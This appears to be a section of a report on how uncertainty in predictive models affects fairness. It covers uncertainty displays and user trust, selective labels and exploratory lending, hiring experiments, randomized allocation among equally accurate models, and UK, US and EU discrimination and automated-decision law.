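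Asking users about a display is also a poor substitute for watching how they use it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype that researchers designed with experts. Users' average confidence in their decisions was almost the same with and without explanations of the AI advice, at 5.75 and 5.69 out of 7. But without explanations, the more confident of the 16 users accepted less advice, which researchers would have missed if they had only asked about confidence. Testing should also include people with weak numeracy and people from the groups the model is least certain about, because a design that works for the average user can still fail them.

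### Trust, or appropriate trust?

Bhatt and colleagues argue that communicating uncertainty can help a system earn trust, but that the aim should be *appropriate* trust. They distinguish between having the right amount of trust overall, given the system's ability, and knowing where the system works well and where it doesn't. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a model is right 90% of the time for group A and 60% for group B, which is 75% overall. Someone who follows 75% of its advice in each group has about the right amount of trust on average, but too little for A and too much for B.

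More information can raise trust without improving people's judgment of a model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a study in which 83 people received different amounts of explanatory material about a discriminatory model. On a seven-point scale, those with the least material rated its fairness across race at 3.9 on average, while those with more rated it at 4.8. Those with the least material also reported more problems with race or gender. The extra material was not specifically about uncertainty, but uncertainty information carries a similar risk. Bhatt and colleagues note that some people may take its mere presence as a sign that the developers are honest.

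Asking users whether they trust a system can't show whether an uncertainty display works. Suppose users accept 80% of correct advice and 80% of wrong advice, and a new display lowers both to 60%. They have become more cautious but no better at spotting mistakes. A useful display would widen the gap between the two figures. A bank should measure both for each group of applicants, since loan officers could get better at spotting the model's mistakes about group A while rejecting more of its correct advice about group B.

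## What happens when decisions determine which data are collected?

A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call the resulting records *selective labels*, because they show outcomes only for people who received a favourable decision. Most of the outcomes can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from the American lender LendingClub, which in 2012 issued 53,367 loans and refused 337,277 applications. About 16% of the borrowers defaulted. If LendingClub had approved every application, the default rate could have been anything from 2%, if none of the refused applicants had defaulted, to 89%, if all of them had.

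### How a group stays unknown

Suppose 75% of the people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and a bank makes a profit if at least 70% of its borrowers repay. It has lent to 1,000 people in group A, of whom 750 repaid, and to 20 in group B, of whom 13 repaid. A repayment rate below 70% happens by chance about one time in five with 20 borrowers, and almost never with 1,000. The bank estimates group B's repayment rate at 65% and refuses the next 100 applicants from that group.

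A year later the bank knows more about group A, but it still has the same 20 records on group B. It refuses the next 200 applicants from group B as well, and these refusals can't produce evidence that refusing them was a mistake.

Wrongly approving a group, by contrast, produces the data needed to correct the mistake. If only 60% of group B would repay but 15 of the first 20 happened to, the bank would lend to the group, lose money and learn that it had overestimated the repayment rate. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes this asymmetry between wrong refusals and wrong approvals.

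More data does not necessarily help. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a new bank using data on American credit scores, which ranged from 300 to 820. The bank first lent only to applicants above a cut-off score, trained a model on their repayments, and then approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 70%. The researchers sampled 10,000 scores for each starting cut-off. When the bank started at 650 or higher, its later decisions were close to useless. Lower starting cut-offs could produce nearly the best possible profit. The high cut-offs led to equal approval rates for Black and white applicants, but a bank can also achieve that by approving everyone or no one.

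Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that a series of hard cut-offs never reaches the best rule if the first is too strict and no update approves anyone whom the previous rule refused. Some learning algorithms produce such updates once they fit their training data perfectly. Others can avoid this problem by extrapolating from approved applicants to refused ones, but the bank cannot check the extrapolation.

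Lenders sometimes guess how refused applicants would have behaved to fill the gap in their data. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues found in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that such guesses have only modest potential to improve credit scoring, and that correcting how lenders evaluate their models is more promising. Evaluation needs correcting because tests on approved applicants alone misstate both accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies, according to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

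### Approving people in order to learn

The alternative is *exploration*, which means approving some applicants partly to find out whether they repay. One rule approves an applicant when:

estimated chance of repaying + margin of error > threshold

For group B, the estimate is 65% and the 95% margin is 21 points. The sum is 86%, so the bank lends. The table assumes 100 applicants from group B in each round, of whom 75 would repay.

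| | Records on B with a hard cut-off | Records on B with exploration | Estimate with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13 of 20 repaid | 13 of 20 repaid | 65% ± 21 |
| After round 1 | 13 of 20 | 88 of 120 | 73% ± 8 |
| After round 2 | 13 of 20 | 163 of 220 | 74% ± 6 |

After one round, the estimate alone is above 70%, so the bank would lend to group B even without the margin. If only 60% of the group repaid, the bank would have 73 repayments from 120 loans after the first round. The estimate plus the margin would then be just under 70%, and the bank would stop lending. Suppose each repaid loan earns 0.3 units and each default costs 0.7, so that the bank breaks even when 70% of loans are repaid. By exploring, the bank would lose 10 units in total if the repayment rate were 60%, but earn 5 units in every round in the good case.

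The margin has to measure epistemic uncertainty, because a bank that used aleatoric uncertainty here could go on exploring forever.

A bank with money for only a few exploratory loans also has to choose among uncertain applicants. Suppose it can make one such loan, and three applicants fall below its 70% threshold. The last three columns show each applicant's chance of getting the loan.

| Estimate | Random | Weighted by estimate | Uncertainty-aware |
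|---|---|---|---|
| 68% ± 1 | 33% | 40% | 0% |
| 60% ± 20 | 33% | 36% | 100% |
| 40% ± 10 | 33% | 24% | 0% |

Weighting by the estimate favours the first applicant, who is the most likely to repay, even though the bank has the least to learn about them. The uncertainty-aware method considers only people whose interval crosses the threshold.

Kilbertus and colleagues avoid the need for a margin with a *semi-logistic* policy. The bank approves everyone who scores above the threshold and gives everyone else a chance of approval that shrinks as their score drops, from about 50% just below the threshold towards zero. It corrects for the uneven sampling by dividing each result by the applicant's chance of approval. If it approves one in ten people of some type, each approved person counts as ten. These estimates become very noisy when the chance of approval is tiny.

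Kilbertus and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, treating release like a loan. A hard cut-off did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds the exploring policies had gained more in total. These policies also had smaller gaps in release rates between white and other defendants. The researchers treated the recorded rearrests as the full truth, although they accept that selective labels probably affect those records too.

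For neural networks, whose margins are hard to calculate, Pacchiano and colleagues add the applicant to the training data as if the loan had been repaid, retrain the model, and approve the loan if the retrained model predicts repayment. Among people whom the current model would refuse, this method was three to five times as likely to approve a good borrower as a bad one, but they did not study fairness.

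### Ten quarters of simulated loans

Lee and colleagues, whose six-part taxonomy of uncertainty appeared earlier, compared exploration methods on 20,000 simulated loan applicants. Each applicant has a group, a salary and a city zone, and a hidden score determines who would repay. The bank sees every outcome in the first quarter and trains a logistic regression. It then updates the model each quarter until the tenth, using only the loans it made. (The paper's list of settings gives eight rounds, not ten.)

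The researchers introduced several kinds of bias, separately and together:

- *Historical bias* lowers one group's actual salary, zone or ability to repay.
- *Measurement bias* makes the recorded salary or repayment wrong for one group.
- *Interaction bias* ties a misleading substitute for salary to group membership.

They compared five policies. One uses the model's estimates without exploring. Three explore, one at random, one by estimated chance of repayment, and one by uncertainty. The fifth, *counterfactual utility*, doesn't explore but includes the estimated value of refused loans in the model's training objective.

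In the main results, when repayment outcomes were biased, counterfactual utility reduced the gaps between groups more than the other four policies did, with little or no loss of profit. Those four performed similarly to one another, and all five performed similarly when outcomes were unbiased.

The appendix covers many more settings, and its results support a different choice, probability-weighted exploration, which earned the most in nearly every condition. Counterfactual utility was consistently the least profitable and ranked worst on fairness when salary records were biased. Both probability-weighted and uncertainty-aware exploration usually left smaller gaps in approval rates than not exploring. But no policy reliably controlled the gap in how often good borrowers were refused, the harm exploration is meant to address. Lee and colleagues conclude that no method dominates and present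 the simulations as illustrations rather than tests of a finished product.

The counterfactual results deserve particular caution. As printed, the training objective counts the expected profit on refused loans as a gain for the bank. If the predictions are accurate, approving and refusing the same person count equally, which contradicts the paper's earlier definition of utility. The paper also calls group 0 the disadvantaged minority, but its equations lower the salary and score of group 1. The sizes of the gaps are therefore easier to interpret than their direction.

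The simulations also don't test the problem that motivates them, because none of the listed settings makes one group rarer in the data and the bank starts with complete outcomes for at least 2,000 people. By a rough calculation, a typical margin with so few features is about 4 percentage points, which leaves the bank little to explore. The margins also assume that a logistic regression has the right form. If it doesn't, they can be too narrow, which would make the bank stop exploring too early.

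Real applicants also react to decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models credit scores that change with the lender's decisions, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that naive ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness over time. Both papers rely on simulated environments.

### Evidence from real lenders and employers

The closest field test of exploration in lending predates this literature. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a South African lender that charged about 200% annual interest. Its loan officers identified 787 refused applicants who were close to acceptable. A computer program then randomly selected some of them for the officers to approve, with a probability of 25% or 50% depending on credit score. The officers complied in 53% of cases.

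Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the 172 resulting loans in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary first loans. The lender still made an estimated $32 per experimental loan. Applicants selected for approval were also about 7 percentage points more likely to have a credit score one and two years later, so the experiment gave other lenders information about some of them too. But the officers chose which instructions to follow, so the results don't show how all 787 would have repaid. The lender merged with a bank before it could change its policy.

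*Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a similar design near Manila, where a lender approved marginal applicants at random, with preset probabilities. A lender can also learn from differences between its loan examiners. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied a British high-cost lender that assigned applicants to examiners almost at random. Using long-run profit as the measure, they found bias against immigrant and older applicants.

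The best evidence on demographic groups comes from hiring. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company, which rejected 95% of applicants before interview. They compared its recruiters with two models. The ordinary model ranks applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model adds a bonus to this estimate for applicants who differ from those in the training data. The bonus is much like the margin in the bank's rule.

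| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model's hiring rate was 5 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's, but both models did far better than the recruiters. Even when the exploring model could not see race, ethnicity or gender, it selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

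These figures come from past records, not a live trial. Li and colleagues could update the models only with applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed, and they estimated the hiring rates from similar interviewees. They also define quality as being hired, so any bias among the company's interviewers would appear as a difference in applicants' quality. The bonus shrinks as data accumulate, so the increase in diversity will last only if the newly interviewed groups do well.

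### Who pays for the learning?

Exploratory loans can hurt the people who receive them. In South Africa, about 49 of the 172 borrowers did not repay in full. On average, applicants selected for approval still did better. Six to 12 months later, they were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and 6 points less likely to report hunger at home, though they showed signs of more stress. These averages do not rule out serious harm to those who defaulted. Lee and colleagues would limit exploration to uncertain cases and to the risk the lender can accept, but a limit based on the lender's risk does not protect a borrower who can't afford the loan.

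Exploratory lending can also harm early applicants for the benefit of later ones. If only 60% of group B would repay, about 40 of the first 100 borrowers would default before the bank learned to refuse the next 100. Lee and colleagues reply that refusing people harms them too, and that people should not suffer for a model's uncertainty when it comes from a history of exclusion. That is a good argument for exploring, but it doesn't establish who should receive the first loans. When the lending budget is fixed, each exploratory loan can also displace an applicant with a higher estimated chance of repaying.

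Another objection to random decisions is that two applicants with identical files can get different answers. Kilbertus and colleagues agree that releasing defendants by coin flip would be unethical. Their semi-logistic policy answers part of the objection because it never randomly refuses someone the model favours. They add that exploration doesn't strictly need randomness, since a bank could approve every tenth applicant instead, though a refused applicant may find that just as arbitrary. The rule that adds a margin to the estimate involves no chance, but it treats two people with the same estimate differently if the bank knows less about one of them.

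Lee and colleagues accept that random decisions may be unlawful in some settings, and cite evidence that people judge a random procedure partly by how familiar it is. Applicants can judge the procedure only if they know about it, and the South African lender did not tell its applicants.

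## When is acting on unequal uncertainty wrong or unlawful?

People can object to a decision based on an uncertain prediction for at least three reasons: the model makes more mistakes about their group, their group faces a slower or harsher procedure, or the result depends on which of several equally good models the decision-maker happened to use.

| Complaint | Example from earlier sections | Does it require comparing groups? |
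|---|---|---|
| More errors | The model refuses 18% of group B's good borrowers and 8% of group A's | Yes |
| Harsher procedure | The bank sends 30% of group B to a loan officer and 20% of group A | Yes |
| Arbitrary result | Two of five equally good models would refuse an applicant whom the other three would approve | No |

An applicant could complain of an arbitrary result even if everyone belonged to the same group. Resolving one complaint can create another. If the bank sends every applicant with conflicting predictions to a loan officer, its choice of model matters less, but one group may wait longer. Discrimination law mainly covers the two complaints about groups.

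### Is an arbitrary decision wrong in itself?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. Jain, Wang and colleagues explain in *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) that Creel and Hellman count a model as arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. By that standard, none of the bank's five equally good models is arbitrary.

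Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, summarise the rest of the argument. One employer's odd hiring criteria do little harm, because a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. The harm becomes serious when every employer uses the same system, because some people then can't get hired anywhere.

Suppose the applicant whom two of the five models would refuse applies to five banks. If all the banks use the same model, picked at random from the five, there is a 40% chance that every bank refuses. If each bank separately picks a model at random, that chance falls to 0.4⁵, or about 1%, although the average number of refusals is still two.

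*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) cites a report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 use the same supplier of hiring software. Companies that customise the software may get different results, but these could still be correlated.

The argument depends on people being able to apply elsewhere. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that law and medicine typically involve a single high-stakes decision with no equivalent alternative. A defendant can't apply to several judges, so one arbitrary sentence can do as much harm as refusals from every bank. US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and Meyer and colleagues cite the argument that a lender will struggle to justify a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

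They also asked 358 Americans about eight uses of AI, from airline seat upgrades to tumour detection. Learning that equally good models can disagree did not significantly change how fair participants thought the system was overall. But when models disagree, participants clearly preferred letting a human expert decide, and choosing at random was the least popular option. They may have imagined a better expert than the bail judges in the earlier study, most of whom did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

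### Should similar applicants draw lots?

Jain, Creel and Wilson defend lotteries when there are more deserving people than places. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a *claim*, a fairness-based reason, such as need or merit, for giving someone a good. If two people have equal claims to one kidney, giving each an equal chance respects both claims. Broome argues that someone with a slightly weaker claim should therefore get a slightly smaller chance rather than none.

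Suppose one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has a 49% chance. Ranking patients by their chance of survival always gives the kidney to the first. A lottery weighted by those chances gives it to the second patient 49% of the time, and lowers the recipient's expected chance of survival from 51% to about 50%.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce a very unfair result. If two patients had survival chances of 99% and 1%, the patient with the 1% chance would win one time in a hundred. Expected survival would fall by about one percentage point, as in the first lottery, but this lottery is worse because someone with a very strong claim could lose to someone with almost none.

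Jain, Creel and Wilson respond with a *partial lottery*. With 400 applicants and 100 places, it could work as follows:

1. Give 50 places to the 50 people with the strongest claims.
2. Hold a weighted lottery for the other 50 places among the next 100 people.
3. Reject the remaining 250.

Researchers used Swiss unemployment records to test several lotteries for places on a support programme. There were places for a quarter of the people, and the aim was to select those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. In one version, the researchers trained 11 models on different samples, gave places to everyone whom all the models selected, and held a weighted lottery among those whom only some selected. With random forests, this allocated 32% of the places by chance. The share of selected people who did stay unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. A lottery of the same size among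 people near the cut-off lowered it to 63.7%.

Another version was for people unlike those in the training data, who might include many members of an under-represented group. It pooled the most unusual fifth of people and randomly shared out among them the places the model would have given to members of that pool. This spread the places more evenly but did not add any. By my calculation from the published rates, each person in the pool had only about a 1% to 4% chance of a place, compared with 25% for people overall.

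-->

Some research funders already use lotteries. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among those that draw at random from all proposals above a quality threshold, and criticizes this method because a clearly weaker proposal can beat a stronger one. In some more elaborate designs, according to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), a tiny change to one review can replace guaranteed selection with a draw among all applicants. The paper proposes a lottery in which small changes in score cause only small changes in the probability of selection.

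Some philosophers accept a larger role for chance. In *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, Vredenburgh (2025) rejects the view that lotteries should only break exact ties. *Fair by chance* (2026) argues that patients' chances of getting a therapy should match their probability scores, even if the therapy goes to some people who benefit less.

Choosing at random between models helps only people whom at least one model would select. Jain, Wang and colleagues give an example with ten people, six of them qualified, and five places. Two equally good models produce only two of the 60 possible selections of four qualified people and one unqualified person. In their healthcare case study, many people were not selected by any of the models they sampled.

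A weighted lottery also carries over any unequal uncertainty in the predictions. In the earlier employer example, very good applicants from group B had lower estimates because their test was noisier, so they would also have a lower chance of winning the lottery. Lotteries therefore address arbitrary results better than they address differences between groups. Jain, Creel and Wilson exclude criminal justice altogether, because defendants are not competing for a limited number of acquittals and each is entitled to a judgment on the facts.

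### How a neutral threshold could break UK law

Sargeant and colleagues examine uncertainty thresholds under the UK's Equality Act 2010. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage, without adequate justification.

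They think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to be direct discrimination. UK courts have generally required a very close match between a neutral criterion and the protected characteristic, such as that between pregnancy and being female. Uncertainty also depends on sample size, missing features and how well the model fits, so its link to race or sex is much looser.

Indirect discrimination is more likely. Suppose the bank withholds predictions above a fixed level of uncertainty, which sends 20% of group A and 30% of group B to a loan officer. If the groups differ in a protected characteristic, a court would ask three questions:

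1. *Is there a rule that applies to everyone?* The uncertainty threshold is one.
2. *Does it put group B at a particular disadvantage?* Sargeant and colleagues argue that longer waits and less consistent decisions are enough.
3. *Is it a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim?* The bank could say that it wants to prevent wrongful refusals. It would have to show that withholding predictions helps to achieve this, and that no less discriminatory alternative would do.

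The last question is the hardest for the bank. Withholding predictions prevents wrongful refusals only if loan officers make fewer of them without the model. The evidence on human overrides gives little reason to think they do. The bank could also recalibrate the model or show uncertain predictions with a warning. The bank's position is weakest if group B's high uncertainty comes from poor calibration that the bank could have corrected.

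This reasoning applies established legal tests to hypothetical systems, so a court might disagree. The disadvantage is especially open to dispute, because some applicants would prefer a loan officer to a model, and data protection law treats access to a human decision-maker as a safeguard. A claimant would have a stronger case with evidence of delays or worse decisions.

### Why a warning is easier to defend

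Sargeant and colleagues consider selective friction legally safer than selective abstention. With friction, everyone goes through the same process, and the decision-maker keeps the model's prediction. Friction is therefore less restrictive, and having it as an option makes abstention harder to justify as necessary.

They apply both methods to a lender and to a judge who uses predictions of reoffending. With friction, an uncertain prediction can lead to four results:

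| Prediction | Human response | Lender's decision | Judge's decision | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Agrees | Refuses the loan | Strict sentence | The person may ignore the warning |
| Low risk | Overrules | Refuses the loan | Strict sentence | Prejudice or dislike of uncertainty may drive the decision |
| Low risk | Agrees | Grants the loan | Light sentence | The person may accept the prediction uncritically |
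| High risk | Overrules | Grants the loan | Light sentence | The person may lack the information to correct the model |

The main concern is that a warning about uncertainty could give a prejudiced lender or judge a reason to overrule a favourable prediction. If this happens more often to members of a protected group, the use of warnings could also be unlawful indirect discrimination. A lender might then need to explain its warnings better, train its staff, or require written reasons for overruling the model.

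The legal advantage of friction therefore doesn't mean that it improves decisions. In the earlier loan example, an officer who distrusts predictions with warnings can widen the gap between groups, and so can an officer who decides without the model.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing if they exercised independent judgment and received five written warnings about its limitations. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and its score can still anchor their decision.

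UK public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before and while they use a system. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove that it was. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body buying a reoffending tool should ask the supplier about calibration within groups. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate in advance.

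### What the rules on automated decisions add

The UK has relaxed its rules on significant decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, a more permissive system of safeguards replaces the general prohibition from 5 February 2026. A lender must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use *special-category data*, such as ethnicity or health records.

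These safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved, which gives lenders a reason to add a reviewer. But a reviewer can introduce prejudice, so adding one to reduce a lender's duties under data protection law could increase its risk under the Equality Act.

Human involvement may not be meaningful even when the model abstains in some cases. In the loan example, the officer decides 50 of the 200 cases unaided but may simply approve the model's answer in the other 150. With friction, an officer who always agrees with the model despite the warnings may not be meaningfully involved either. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the uncertainty, any warning, and the officer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing.

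The ICO (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance about these rules from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Its draft impact assessment cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### How US and EU law compare

US disparate-impact law uses a similar test. Jain, Wang and colleagues explain that a company can defend a model with unequal effects as a business necessity, but can still lose if the claimant identifies a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose. If many models are equally accurate, the claimant has more alternatives to choose from. But a model with a smaller gap between groups among past applicants may have a larger one among future applicants.

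Federal support for disparate-impact claims has weakened. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing such claims from its credit discrimination rules. But an executive order cannot repeal the disparate-impact provisions for employment that Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

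Under EU equality law, as in the UK, a neutral rule with unequal effects must be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts automated decisions more than UK law now does. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Adding a loan officer who follows the score would therefore not necessarily avoid the rules.

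The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many that police use to assess the risk of reoffending. The Act requires human oversight of these systems that accounts for people's tendency to defer to them, but it does not require equal uncertainty across groups. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

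### When equalising uncertainty is itself restricted

Many remedies for unequal uncertainty use an applicant's group membership, which can create a new legal problem. Sargeant and colleagues list separate uncertainty thresholds for each group as a less discriminatory alternative to a single threshold. Suppose a lender withholds predictions above 0.90 bits of entropy for men and 0.95 for women. If a man and a woman both have predictions with 0.92 bits, the lender would withhold only the man's, because of his sex. If withholding a prediction is a disadvantage, this could be direct discrimination, which UK law almost never allows a lender to justify. Using ethnicity in an automated decision would also bring back the stricter limits on special-category data.

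The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits American employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex, even if the adjustment makes the scores more accurate. If the groups in the earlier example were defined by race or sex, the Act would prohibit the most accurate ranking, which multiplied group A's test scores by 0.8 and group B's by 0.5.

Removing group membership also has drawbacks. Lee, Alvero and colleagues describe earlier research, at the university where they ran their admissions experiment, which found that removing race from the ranking algorithms made the highest-ranked applicants less diverse without meaningfully improving their academic merit. It also made results more arbitrary for most applicants.

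Lee and colleagues, who studied exploratory lending, distinguish giving applicants whose predictions are uncertain a better chance from favouring a minority group. The distinction is clear if the bank calculates uncertainty from each applicant's financial record, but much less clear if it calculates one margin of error for everyone in group B, as in the earlier example, because group membership then affects who gets a loan. Lee and colleagues also warn that random exploration could breach European non-discrimination law in some circumstances, because it can treat identical applicants differently.

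Using group data to test a model is usually safer than using it to decide individual cases. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, so they often have to infer it even for testing, which introduces errors into audits.
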